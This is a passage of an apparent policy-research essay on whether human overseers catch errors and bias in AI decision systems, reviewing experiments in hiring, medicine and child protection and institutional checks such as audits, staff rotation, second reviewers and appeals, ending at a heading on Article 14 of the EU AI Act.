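The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would stop an AI system from discriminating (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers against the clock and decide how much of a loan to repay. They used the results to train two kinds of system to predict who would perform well. The "fair" kind ignored gender and nationality, while the "generic" kind took them into account and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans.

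In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of these applicants. About a third decided alone, a third saw the fair system's grades, and a third saw the generic system's. The researchers told participants which kind of system they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals still followed the discriminatory system as readily as the fair one. Those who decided alone tended to favour women. That preference disappeared with the fair system and turned into a preference for men with the generic system. The fair system did not remove nationality bias. Participants' own preferences influenced their choices equally in all three groups.

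Gaudeul and colleagues describe the result as algorithm aversion because participants ignored the advice so often. Even when one applicant's grade was two steps higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, and most would have earned more by always following the system. Their frequent overrides did not cancel out the system's discrimination.

Participants in the experiment earned more if the applicant they chose did well, and the generic system predicted this more accurately than the fair one, at about 91 per cent compared with 85 per cent. Anyone who overrode the generic system for the sake of fairness therefore risked losing money. This incentive makes the experiment more realistic, because employers reward performance too, but it also makes it hard to tell whether participants failed to notice the discrimination or noticed and accepted it.

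A later experiment at the University of Washington examined a similar question, though it was not a replication. According to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, participants repeatedly picked three of five candidates to interview, first without advice and then with simulated recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased by race. Norton (2026), in *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*, reports that people follow biased hiring advice about 90 per cent of the time. This rate is much higher than in the European experiment, perhaps because the qualified candidates in Washington had equal credentials, so following the advice seemed to have no downside. In both experiments, people's choices took on some of the system's bias.

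### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Doctors have done both better and worse than this. In one randomised trial, reported by NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. About 70 per cent did. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted serious errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those physicians reasoned significantly less accurately than the others, although everyone had completed a 20-hour course on AI.

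Physicians resisted wrong advice from an AI tool in a larger study, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. Nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, diagnosed skin conditions with a tool that explained its reasoning. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account by the lead author's department, reports that the explanations improved lay people's accuracy by about 13 per cent when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21 per cent when it was wrong. The physicians' accuracy held steady when the AI was wrong. Medical students, who had the knowledge but less practice, deferred to wrong advice more than the physicians did.

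Cardiologists also did well in a randomised trial of AMIE, a medical language model. They reported clinically significant hallucinations, meaning invented details, in 6.5 per cent of its responses. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* concludes that cardiologists overseeing the model usually identified the hallucinations, and that the combination led to fewer errors overall. Many of the hallucinations were mild, such as an assumption about the patient's sex, which a cardiologist can check in the patient's file in seconds.

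How easily an overseer can check the output may explain much of the difference between these results. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, cites evidence that people defer to an AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. A doctor can look again at a patch of skin or a line in a scan report, but to check a whole diagnosis she may have to work it out from scratch, after reading a fluent argument for the wrong answer. Similarly, a caseworker can probably check how many weeks a claimant worked more easily than whether she had a good reason to resign.

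### Caseworkers and judges

The best field evidence comes from child protection, which is also the closest setting to a benefits office. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial covering 4,681 children in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday to decide which reports of suspected abuse or neglect to investigate. For about half of the families, chosen at random, the team could see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted how likely the child was to enter foster care within two years.

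Access to the score reduced children's hospital admissions for injuries by 21 per cent. An index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations, a modest and barely statistically significant effect (p = 0.046). The teams chose better cases to investigate, without investigating more of them or simply following the score. The score was based mainly on the family's history and took no account of the new allegation, which the workers had just heard read aloud. Notes of their discussions suggest that the score led them to focus on what had changed in the family.

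This is a success for human judgement, but it does not quite show that one capable person can oversee a system. The workers decided in teams led by a supervisor and had to agree unanimously, so the county already had a collective safeguard. The trial also compared only teams with and without the score, because legal and practical constraints ruled out a group in which the algorithm decided alone. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams would have beaten the algorithm, but they could not test this directly.

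Research on judges is more mixed. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a comparison in which an American risk tool's bail recommendations were too harsh and were wrong more often than the judges' own decisions. A judge who overrode that tool would usually have been right to trust herself. They also describe an analysis in which a model trained only to predict judges' decisions made better release decisions than the judges did. This suggests that the judges had sound general rules but applied them inconsistently. In Kentucky, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), judges adjusted their decisions to a new risk tool but later returned to their old habits, so a trial in the first months might have been misleading.

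### Unable to see the error, or unwilling to act on it

Laux expects institutional checks to help more with wrong incentives than with a lack of competence, so how much they help depends on which of the two leads overseers to miss errors.

*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) argues that the usual ways of rewarding people who work with AI encourage them to rely on it too much, and proposes a different scheme. In an experiment with 180 participants, the new scheme significantly reduced overreliance. This is good evidence that some people who defer too much are able to do better, although a small experiment cannot show how large the effect would be among caseworkers with careers and managers.

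In interviews after the hiring and lending experiment, professionals put their company's interests ahead of fairness, which also points to incentives. However, Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed only 13 volunteers, who may not be typical. The interviews also revealed a problem of competence, because participants said they never found out whether their decisions had been right. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the system.

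The effects of boredom and time pressure are harder to judge from these experiments. The physicians had six cases, the hiring managers 12 pairs and the radiologists 50 mammograms, so the results don't show how overseers perform late in a long day, after years in the same job. Performance could well be worse in real offices, though overseers there also face real consequences, which might make them more careful. Reviewers depend on their employer for time, evidence and authority, and Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, warn that review becomes nominal when reviewers lack any of these.

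Even a skilled and willing overseer cannot detect some errors alone. Sánchez describes a commercial model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which hundreds of American hospitals adopted before anyone had independently evaluated it. A later study of 38,455 hospital stays found that the model missed two-thirds of cases and that about 88 per cent of its alerts were false alarms. Doctors, who saw one alert at a time, had used it routinely without realising how poor it was.

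### Training, time and the order of advice

Training is the most popular remedy, but there is little evidence that it works. The physicians whom ChatGPT misled had all taken the same 20-hour course, so that training was not enough to protect them. The trial cannot show whether they would have done even worse without it because, as Sánchez points out, it had no untrained group. Years of practice, which a course can't provide, seem to help more, judging by the skin study and the mammography experiment.

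There is even less evidence for workload limits. None of these experiments varied how many cases an overseer handled, so the argument for giving a caseworker twelve minutes per file instead of four rests on common sense. It is still a fairly good argument, since caseworkers need enough time to read each file.

Many designers recommend that people form their own view before they see the AI's. In the skin study, everyone, including the physicians, deferred more when the AI's answer came first. But another randomised trial found no advantage in answering first. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 clinicians diagnose written cases with a language model set up to compare its reasoning with theirs. Clinicians scored 75 per cent with conventional resources, 82 per cent when they answered before seeing the AI's analysis, and 85 per cent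 when they saw the analysis first. The difference between 82 and 85 was not statistically significant, but the trial was too small to detect one of that size. The clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first did score significantly higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, by about nine percentage points.

These findings are compatible. Seeing good advice early raises a doctor's average score because most of the advice is right, but it may also make her worse at catching the few wrong answers. An office that mainly wants accurate decisions might show the caseworker the recommendation at once. An office that wants her to check the system should make her commit to a view first, and accept that she will sometimes stick to a worse answer.

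Everett and colleagues also found that in the second arrangement, where clinicians answered first and pasted their answers into the system, the AI tended to agree with them. In 48 per cent of sampled cases, all three of the clinician's diagnoses also appeared in the AI's supposedly independent list, compared with 3 per cent when the AI had gone first. A second opinion isn't worth much if either the person or the system sees the other's answer before giving their own.

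The trial is still encouraging for defenders of operator control. In an earlier trial with the same cases, physicians with ordinary access to GPT-4 scored 76 per cent, hardly better than the 74 per cent scored by those without it. The structured version produced clear gains with a similar model. But in 8 per cent of cases, clinicians in the second-opinion group scored lower on diagnosis and next steps after seeing the AI's analysis.

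### Losing the skill to oversee

Even a well-trained overseer may lose her skill once the AI does the work that kept her in practice, as the World Economic Forum article warned. Sánchez found one study that measured this directly, at four endoscopy centres in Poland. Doctors there had started using an AI system that points out adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. The researchers looked only at colonoscopies done without the AI, in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent.

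The study covered 1,443 procedures by 19 experienced doctors, and the fall was statistically significant. But the procedures were not randomised, so the patients or the season may have differed between the two periods. Three months is also a very short time to lose a skill acquired over many years. The doctors may instead have got used to waiting for the system to point something out, in which case the remedy might be quicker than retraining.

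Something similar can happen while the AI is running. In a small eye-tracking study that Sánchez also reviews, ten breast-screening readers from the British health service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Among the cancers that the AI had missed, the readers typically found 71 per cent when working alone and 39 per cent with the AI. The absence of a prompt seems to have reassured them.

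The World Economic Forum article proposes that overseers regularly do the work without the system, much as pilots must sometimes fly without the autopilot. A benefits office could have each caseworker decide a few claims a week before the system processes them. This would keep caseworkers in practice and give the office a record of their unaided judgement to compare with the decisions they make with the system's help.

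### Whether better AI makes oversight easier

A more accurate system leaves fewer errors to catch, so results can improve even if overseers get worse at catching them. In a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, radiologists who used AI found 6.4 breast cancers per 1,000 women screened, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading. Specificity did not fall, and reading work fell by 44 per cent. These results show that the combination works well, but not how often the radiologists corrected the AI.

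An individual overseer can become less useful, or even harmful, as the system improves. Suppose a system makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 recommendations, and a caseworker catches 30 of them but wrongly overturns 1 per cent of the correct ones, or about ten. The office ends up with about 30 wrong decisions instead of 50. Now suppose a new version makes only ten mistakes. If she still catches 60 per cent of the mistakes and wrongly overturns 1 per cent of the correct recommendations, the office ends up with about 14 wrong decisions, when the system alone would have made ten. Claimants are still better off than under the old system, but her reviews now do more harm than good. This may partly explain why the 2024 meta-analysis found losses where the AI was better than the people.

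AI systems have also taken on longer tasks, which are harder to check. An AI agent may search, calculate, write and test for an hour before a person sees the result. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing the final output does not reliably catch an agent's errors, so people need to supervise it while it works. Overseers would then have to do more than click "confirm" or "reject" at the end.

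*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) observed 36 people overseeing agents. They ran tests and inspected the results, but they did not produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, although their success in finding defects varied widely. Better interfaces may not solve this. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed an interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

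Most research of this kind uses artificial tasks, a limitation that *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises, and little of it follows people through their ordinary work. Still, it seems fairly clear that better AI will often improve decisions while making it harder for one person to notice the remaining mistakes.

### What the evidence does for each position

The evidence for operator control is better than its critics sometimes suggest. The social workers knew about the new allegation, the cardiologists could check the file, and the physicians in the skin study had years of practice to weigh against the AI's explanation. An office can try to reproduce those conditions by giving caseworkers information that the system lacks and recommendations they can verify quickly. But it cannot assume that a trained person with the power to override the system will be enough.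 The physicians misled by ChatGPT were trained and free to ignore it, and the hiring managers had even received a warning.

If only accuracy matters, the case for deferring to the system looks strong, because most participants in the hiring and lending experiment would have earned more by always following its advice. But with the generic system, they would also have passed on all of its bias against women. Green's demand for testing before use is more convincing, because results vary so much with the task and the design that a hospital or benefits office can hardly predict its own results from another organisation's.

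The finding that best supports the institutional view is that overseers often do not know how well they are doing, so somebody else has to compare their decisions with outcomes. People checking agents felt equally confident whether or not they were finding the defects, and doctors could not see the sepsis model's failure from the bedside. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), the longer report on the hiring and lending experiment, recommends moving from individual oversight to an integrated system that monitors results and gives overseers data on their own performance and biases.

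But their experiment did not test such a system, and none of the other trials put an auditor or appeals clerk behind the overseer to measure how many of the missed errors that person caught. Auditors and clerks would also have limited time, answer to an employer and tend to believe fluent explanations. The failures of individual overseers are a good reason to want a further check, but also some reason to doubt that the people who carry it out will do much better.

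## Do audits, rotation, second reviewers and appeals correct errors?

Most of the evidence on whether checks on overseers work comes from outside AI. Researchers have studied auditors in factories, rotation in banks and customs offices, and second readers in hospitals. Statistics on appeals are also available wherever people can challenge a decision. Some of the people in these studies lacked skill and others had reasons to ignore problems, which are the weaknesses that worry Laux.

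### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best test of auditing is a two-year field experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India where factories that could cause serious pollution must submit an audit every year. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran the experiment with the state's pollution regulator and reported it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

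Under the ordinary rules, each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The regulator could strike off an auditor for a false report, and no audit firm could serve the same factory for more than three years in a row. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, when a proper one would typically have cost around 40,000, so many auditors probably skipped some of the measurements.

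Duflo and colleagues sent independent engineering colleges to repeat the auditors' readings. For particulate matter (soot and dust), auditors had reported 93 per cent of factories as within the legal limit, but 59 per cent of the second readings were above it. The auditors had placed 73 per cent of factories in a narrow band just below the limit, where only 19 per cent of the second readings fell. Across all pollutants, about 29 per cent of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

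The researchers put roughly half of the experiment's 473 factories, chosen at random, under new rules. They assigned each of these factories an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers rechecked a fifth of the readings without warning. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

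Auditors working under the new rules were 80 per cent less likely to report false compliance. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they too reported false compliance less often under the new rules than under the old. The auditors evidently knew how to measure pollution but had been paid not to, which fits Laux's expectation that institutional checks help more with incentives than with competence. The factories also polluted less, with average emissions falling by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest factories cut back.

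The new rules were introduced together, so we cannot tell from the experiment which one mattered most. Duflo and colleagues think the rules depended on one another. Rechecks alone would have done little if factories could still hire auditors known for leniency. The regulator was also willing to punish factories, and had cut off the water or electricity of about a tenth of them in the year before the experiment. If it had never acted on the auditors' reports, more honest reporting would probably not have reduced emissions.

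### How far the Gujarat result carries over

An AI provider that chooses and pays its auditor creates the same conflict of interest as the factories did. *Trust and Transparency in AI* (McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues, 2025) reports compliance interviews with 15 people who work with AI in Ireland and Britain. Two mentioned financial pressure on auditors to sign off, and ten complained of having to take other companies' compliance on blind faith. The researchers recruited through their own contacts, so the interviews show only that some people in the industry have this worry.

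The rechecks are harder to copy where decisions depend on judgement. A second engineer can measure the same chimney with the same equipment, and a large gap between the two readings suggests that somebody made a mistake. But two experts who reread a refusal of unemployment benefit may disagree in good faith about whether the claimant had a good reason to leave her job. If an office paid reviewers according to how often they agreed with a second reviewer, the reviewers would learn to guess the second reviewer's opinion.

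Many errors in a benefits file are clear-cut, though. A second reader can check whether the employer's dates match the payslips, or whether the caseworker overlooked a letter in the file. An office could hold its auditors to account for finding these errors and use disputed judgements only for discussion, but it would then know less about its hardest cases than the Gujarat regulator knew about chimney emissions.

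### Bias audits in New York

New York City has the longest record of compulsory audits for AI hiring tools, under Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023. As DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains, an employer that uses a covered tool must have it independently audited every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and race, or gives them a high score, and divides each group's rate by the highest rate. The law sets no minimum for this ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool.

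Few employers have published audit reports or notices. For *Null Compliance* (2024), student researchers spent up to half an hour searching each employer's website. They found 14 audit reports and 12 notices among 267 employers with open jobs in the city, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*.

Nobody can tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it applies to them. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human. An employer whose recruiters officially make every decision can therefore conclude that it needs no audit. If those recruiters in fact confirm whatever the tool recommends, neither they nor an auditor is checking the tool.

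The audits that did appear were often weak. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected all 116 they could find up to November 2024. Some relied on invented test data, and in at least one case the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. Auditors may also pool data from several employers that use the same tool, and readers often could not tell how much of the data, if any, came from the company that posted the audit.

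Missing data caused the most trouble. In 83 per cent of the audits, information on sex or race was missing for some applicants. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The women's selection rate divided by the men's is 0.8, which just satisfies a common American rule of thumb for spotting discrimination. If the tool also rejected 20 women who had not stated their sex, the women's rate is 40 out of 120 and the ratio falls to 0.67. Where an audit gave the number missing, Gerchick and colleagues worked out the worst case for each group by assuming that every missing applicant belonged to it. On that unlikely assumption, 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. If the missing applicants resembled the others, the figure was 28 per cent.

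One auditor declared that tools had "passed" its audits, including some in which data was missing for most applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published case in which this auditor had failed a tool. They also found 13 reports that the employer had followed with another the next year, almost always from the same auditor.

New York's arrangement looks much like Gujarat's original one, since the client picks and pays the auditor and nobody routinely repeats the work. The comparison is loose, and the New York record can't show that different rules would have produced better audits. The law also covers only the tool, so an employer could comply fully without anyone examining how its recruiters use the recommendations. A check on overseers would have to examine that use.

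### The state's audit of the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how well the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law. The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. According to DLA Piper, the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which had the relevant expertise.

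The department relied mainly on complaints, and few arrived. When the Comptroller's staff rang the city's helpline to make test complaints, 75 per cent of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting Group, which carries out many of these bias audits. An official who judged the law by the number of complaints would have thought it was working well.

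Here a second overseer, the Comptroller, found potential violations that the department had missed, which is some of the most direct evidence for the institutional view. It also supports Laux's preference for several bodies with comparable skills, because the Comptroller could repeat the department's work and had no stake in its record. But the violations were only potential, and the department denied that there was evidence of widespread non-compliance.

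The Comptroller's findings also did not bind the department, so the audit could show that it was missing most of the problems without making it correct this. The department agreed to adopt ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better handling of complaints and more use of technical experts. It declined to research why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, or to fully investigate those the Comptroller had identified. It said it relied on complaints because it lacked resources.

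### Rotation and bribery

The classic experiment on rotation tested a German government policy of moving officials out of posts where they might be bribed. Abbink (1999), in *Staff Rotation*, had students play a game in pairs for 30 rounds, one as a firm and the other as an official. The firm could offer the official up to nine talers, the experiment's currency, and the experimenter tripled whatever the official accepted. The official then chose between an honest option, which gave each player 36 talers, and one that gave the firm 56 and the official 30 but took three talers from each of the 16 other people in the session.

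An official who received no bribe would lose six talers by favouring the firm. If the official accepted a bribe of six talers and favoured the firm, both players ended up with 48 talers and the others lost 48 between them. Each accepted bribe also carried a 0.3 per cent chance that the pair would forfeit everything they had earned.

Officials chose the harmful option in 43.3 per cent of rounds when they stayed paired with the same firm, and in 14.3 per cent when pairs were rematched at random every round. Rematching also lowered the average bribe from 2.93 talers to 1.65. Rotation removes the reason an official has to earn the next bribe when he expects to meet the same firm again.

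In later experiments, rotation mostly reduced corruption among officials, but its effect on the people who bribe them varied. *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle* (Fisar, Krčál and colleagues, 2020) found that rotation reduced the share of bribes accepted but not the share of firms offering them. In *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, officials from both countries became less corrupt under rotation. German firms offered fewer bribes, but Chinese firms' willingness to bribe hardly changed.

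Real offices can't give every client a new official each time, and the evidence from them is thin. U4's *The efficacy of geographic staff rotation in preventing corruption*, a review for anti-corruption practitioners, concentrates on customs officers. Moldova's customs service reported that after it moved 80 per cent of the staff at one office, the office collected more in a week than in the previous month. In Serbia in the 1990s, however, corrupt networks quickly adapted when officers moved to new border crossings. Rotation also does little good if the replacements are just as corrupt. Several rounds failed in Shenzhen, in southern China, where the division concerned had copied bribery practices from other divisions.

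### Rotation when the problem is a hidden mistake

Overseers of AI who protect their own past decisions are probably a greater danger than those who take bribes. A caseworker may keep quiet about her own mistake, and an auditor may avoid reopening a judgement she made last year. Bank lending is a closer comparison than cases of bribery, because loan officers have to report on borrowers they manage themselves.

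Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2008), in *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm*, studied internal reports from a commercial bank that routinely rotated borrowers from one loan officer to another. Officers tended not to report bad news that reflected poorly on their own ability. When they expected a colleague to take over soon, their reports became more accurate and contained more bad news, because admitting a problem hurt an officer's career less than having a successor expose it.

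Rotation works only if the successor can tell what went wrong and whose fault it was. Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri (2020), in *Costs of Job Rotation*, point out that some of what a loan officer knows is "soft", meaning that nobody else can verify it. If a loan goes bad after a handover, the bank may be unable to tell which officer was to blame, so both have less reason to make an effort. Bhowal and colleagues found that rotation could harm performance in these conditions.

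This makes the written record very important for AI oversight. If a caseworker notes which payslip led her to confirm a refusal, her successor can check the decision against it. If she writes only "reviewed and agreed", rotation loses her local knowledge without exposing any errors.

Financial auditing provides the best evidence of rotation's drawbacks. Italy has required listed companies to change audit firms at fixed intervals since 1975. In a 2015 study of the Italian system, Cameran, Francis and colleagues found that incoming auditors worked about 17 per cent more hours than normal in their first year. Even so, the quality of audited earnings was lower in the first three years than later in the auditor's term. Researchers can measure earnings quality only indirectly, so it is uncertain exactly how long quality stays lower. But if auditors take about three years to learn a client, a three-year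 limit would mean that every audit was done by someone still learning.

Gujarat already limited how long an auditor could work for the same factory, and its auditors still misreported on a large scale. The factory chose the next auditor, so a reputation for leniency still helped auditors win work. Laux proposes rotation as a protection against capture, but on this evidence it offers little protection unless someone other than the client appoints the auditor.

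### When two reviewers must agree

Laux doubts that a second reviewer improves competence and thinks a law meant to improve judgement would require three people. Whether he is right depends on which mistakes matter and how common they are.

Suppose a reviewer confirms or rejects each match proposed by a facial recognition system. She wrongly confirms 20 per cent of false matches and wrongly rejects 10 per cent of true ones. If a second reviewer with the same error rates must also confirm each match, and their mistakes are independent, the pair will wrongly confirm only 4 per cent of false matches (0.2 × 0.2). But they will both confirm only 81 per cent of true matches (0.9 × 0.9), so the share wrongly rejected rises from 10 to 19 per cent.

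Two reviewers' mistakes are rarely independent, because a blurred photograph that misleads one is likely to mislead the other. Correlation measures how far their mistakes coincide, from 0 for independent mistakes to 1 for identical ones. If each reviewer wrongly confirms 20 per cent of false matches and the correlation is 0.5, the chance that both wrongly confirm a false match is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 12 per cent. The second reviewer will therefore repeat the first's mistake 60 per cent of the time.

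| Arrangement | False matches confirmed | True matches rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 20% | 10% |
| Two who must agree, independent mistakes | 4% | 19% |
| Two who must agree, correlation of 0.5 | 12% | 14.5% |
| Majority of three, independent mistakes | 10.4% | 2.8% |

The second reviewer reduces the number of false matches accepted but increases the number of true matches rejected. If 900 of 1,000 proposed matches are true, one reviewer makes 110 mistakes and two independent reviewers make 175. If only 100 are true, one reviewer makes 190 mistakes and two make 55. At these error rates, the second reviewer reduces total mistakes whenever more than 36 per cent of the proposed matches are false. If the reviewers' mistakes are equally correlated for true and false matches, the threshold stays the same but the second reviewer changes the total by less.

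Laux is therefore right that requiring two people to agree does not improve their judgement in general, while a majority of three reduces both kinds of error. But his conclusion is too strong for a task like police facial recognition, where false matches may be very common. The Detroit police chief thought his system was wrong 96 per cent of the time, and at that rate a second independent reviewer would prevent most of the remaining mistakes. Even where false matches are rarer, preventing wrongful arrests may justify missing more true matches.

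A third reviewer needs to see only the matches on which the first two disagree, since the results are the same as for a majority vote of all three. If the reviewers' mistakes are independent, she would see 32 per cent of the false matches and 18 per cent of the true ones.

### Whether reviewers make the same mistakes

Breast screening offers real data on this arrangement. A 2008 review by Taylor and Potts combined 17 studies that compared two readers of a mammogram with one. Two readers found more cancers but called back more women for further tests. When an arbitrator settled their disagreements, they found more cancers and called back fewer women than a single reader did. This result fits the calculation fairly well, since the arbitrator supplies the third opinion that Laux wanted.

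Fingerprint comparison is closer to the biometric systems that the AI Act singles out. In a 2011 study by Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 169 examiners each compared about 100 pairs of prints, working separately and without knowing one another's conclusions. They wrongly declared a match in 0.1 per cent of the comparisons where the prints came from different people, and missed 7.5 per cent of the true matches. A second examination under the same conditions would have caught all the false matches and most of the missed ones.

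In casework, the second examiner often knows the first one's conclusion. After the Madrid train bombings of 2004, an FBI computer search produced 20 candidates for a fingerprint found on a bag of detonators. An examiner matched the print to one of them, Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Two FBI colleagues and a court-appointed outside expert agreed. Mayfield spent two weeks in custody before the Spanish police matched the print to somebody else. The later examiners had known what the first had decided, and the computer had picked out candidates because their prints looked similar to the one on the bag.

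If two caseworkers both see an AI system's "refuse" recommendation before they open the file, a mistaken recommendation can mislead them both, even if they work separately. A second reviewer who decides from the file alone, without seeing the recommendation or her colleague's view, is more likely to make different mistakes. She also takes longer, which is presumably why offices prefer to show her both.

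Second reviewers are also meant to guard against bad motives, but the experimental results are discouraging. Schickora (2011) tested the four-eyes principle in a standard bribery game by having two people play the official together. The pairs behaved more corruptly than individuals did. In their messages, arguments about profit tended to win, and concern for the people they were harming dropped out. In a 2015 experiment by Weisel and Shalvi, one player rolled a die and reported the number, then a partner did the same, and both earned money if the numbers matched. The pairs reported a match 82 per cent of the time, compared with the roughly 17 per cent expected from honest reporting.

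In both experiments, the two people shared the profits of misconduct. Braithwaite's jurors have no such common interest, so the results do not refute his case for collective decisions. The results are, however, evidence against pairing two caseworkers whose team earns a bonus for clearing its queue. A reviewer from another team, whose pay does not depend on that queue, would be a better choice.

### Who appeals and who wins

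Appeals have an advantage over the other checks because the person who appeals usually has a strong interest in finding the mistake, but they can correct only the decisions that someone challenges. In Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the American public health insurance for older people, insurers require doctors to get approval before giving certain treatments. KFF, a health policy research organisation, reported that the insurers refused about 3.2 million such requests in 2023, in full or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed against only 11.7 per cent of the refusals, but 81.7 per cent of those appeals succeeded at least partly.

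About 370,000 refusals went to appeal, and the insurers reversed roughly 300,000 of them. Some 2.8 million were not appealed. A success rate above 80 per cent is striking, particularly as the first stage of appeal goes back to the insurer that made the decision. It does not mean that four in five refusals were wrong, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a good case, and some appeals succeed because the doctor sends a document that was missing the first time.

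An audit gives a better idea of how many unchallenged refusals were wrong. For a 2022 report, the inspector general of the American health department had experts examine a random sample of refusals from one week in 2019. They concluded that 13 per cent of the requests had met Medicare's coverage rules. If even a tenth of the 2.8 million unchallenged refusals in 2023 were wrong, about 280,000 patients went without an approval they should have had, nearly as many as won on appeal.

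People who are ill, speak the language poorly or trust the official letter are less likely to challenge a decision, so an office that relies on appeals to find its mistakes will miss many, and those it finds may not be typical. A random sample includes people who don't appeal, but auditing it helps nobody outside the sample unless the office reopens similar cases. Appeals and audits therefore complement each other.

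### Dutch parents and the Council of State

Appeals also fail when the court makes the same mistake as the office. For years, the Dutch tax authority demanded that parents repay childcare benefits, often tens of thousands of euros, because of small errors such as a missing signature or an unpaid contribution. It read the law as all or nothing, so a parent who could not account for part of the cost lost the entire benefit.

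In the Netherlands, an algorithm helped choose which applications officials examined. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the system used whether applicants had Dutch nationality as one of its indicators, and that this was discriminatory. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the official who received a high-risk case got no explanation of why the system had selected it. An individual overseer could hardly have corrected the bias, because she had no means of seeing it.

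Parents went to court, but the Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, accepted the all-or-nothing reading until October 2019, and lower courts mostly followed it. The National Ombudsman had criticised the authority's treatment of more than 200 families in 2017 but had no power to stop it. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned the following month. The Council of State later acknowledged that it had kept to its strict line for too long.

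The judges were formally independent of the tax authority, but that was not enough. Laux's scheme relies on outside bodies that can challenge one another, and here the most powerful outside body had adopted the tax authority's view of the law. The ombudsman, journalists and a few persistent lawyers and members of parliament eventually ended the consensus between the courts and the tax authority. This supports having several routes of challenge, but it also shows that families may wait a long time for one to work.

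### Robodebt and the unpublished rulings

Australia's appeal body recognised the error sooner. From 2015, a government scheme later known as Robodebt looked for people who had been overpaid benefits. It took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year and compared the result with the income they had reported each fortnight. Suppose a woman earned 26,000 Australian dollars between July and December, then lost her job and claimed benefit from January until the tax year ended in June. The averaging gave her an income of 1,000 dollars in every fortnight of the year, including those in which she had truthfully reported none. The government then told her to repay the benefit unless she could prove the averaged figure wrong. Over time, it also removed much of the human checking that had caught such cases.

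In 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled for the claimants in several cases, finding that averaging could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, and because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, other people who received the same kind of letter could not learn about the rulings. The scheme continued for more than two years, until the government conceded in a Federal Court case in November 2019 that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. By then it had wrongly claimed about 1.7 billion dollars from some 430,000 people.

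The tribunal corrected individual decisions but could not correct the system, because the agency could treat each defeat as a single case and settle it. If the law had required it either to challenge Carney's rulings in a public court or to apply them to everyone in the same position, the agency would have had to defend averaging openly in 2017.

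## Does Article 14 allow or require institutional checks?

No law obliged the Australian agency to apply Carney's rulings to anyone except the claimants in front of him. A benefits office in the EU would have to look for such a duty in the AI Act, starting with Article 14. The office may certainly audit its caseworkers, but it is much less clear whether it breaks the law if nobody ever checks what a trained and well-equipped caseworker confirms. No court has decided the point because the article does not apply yet, and the text supports reasonable arguments on both sides.

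### The case against

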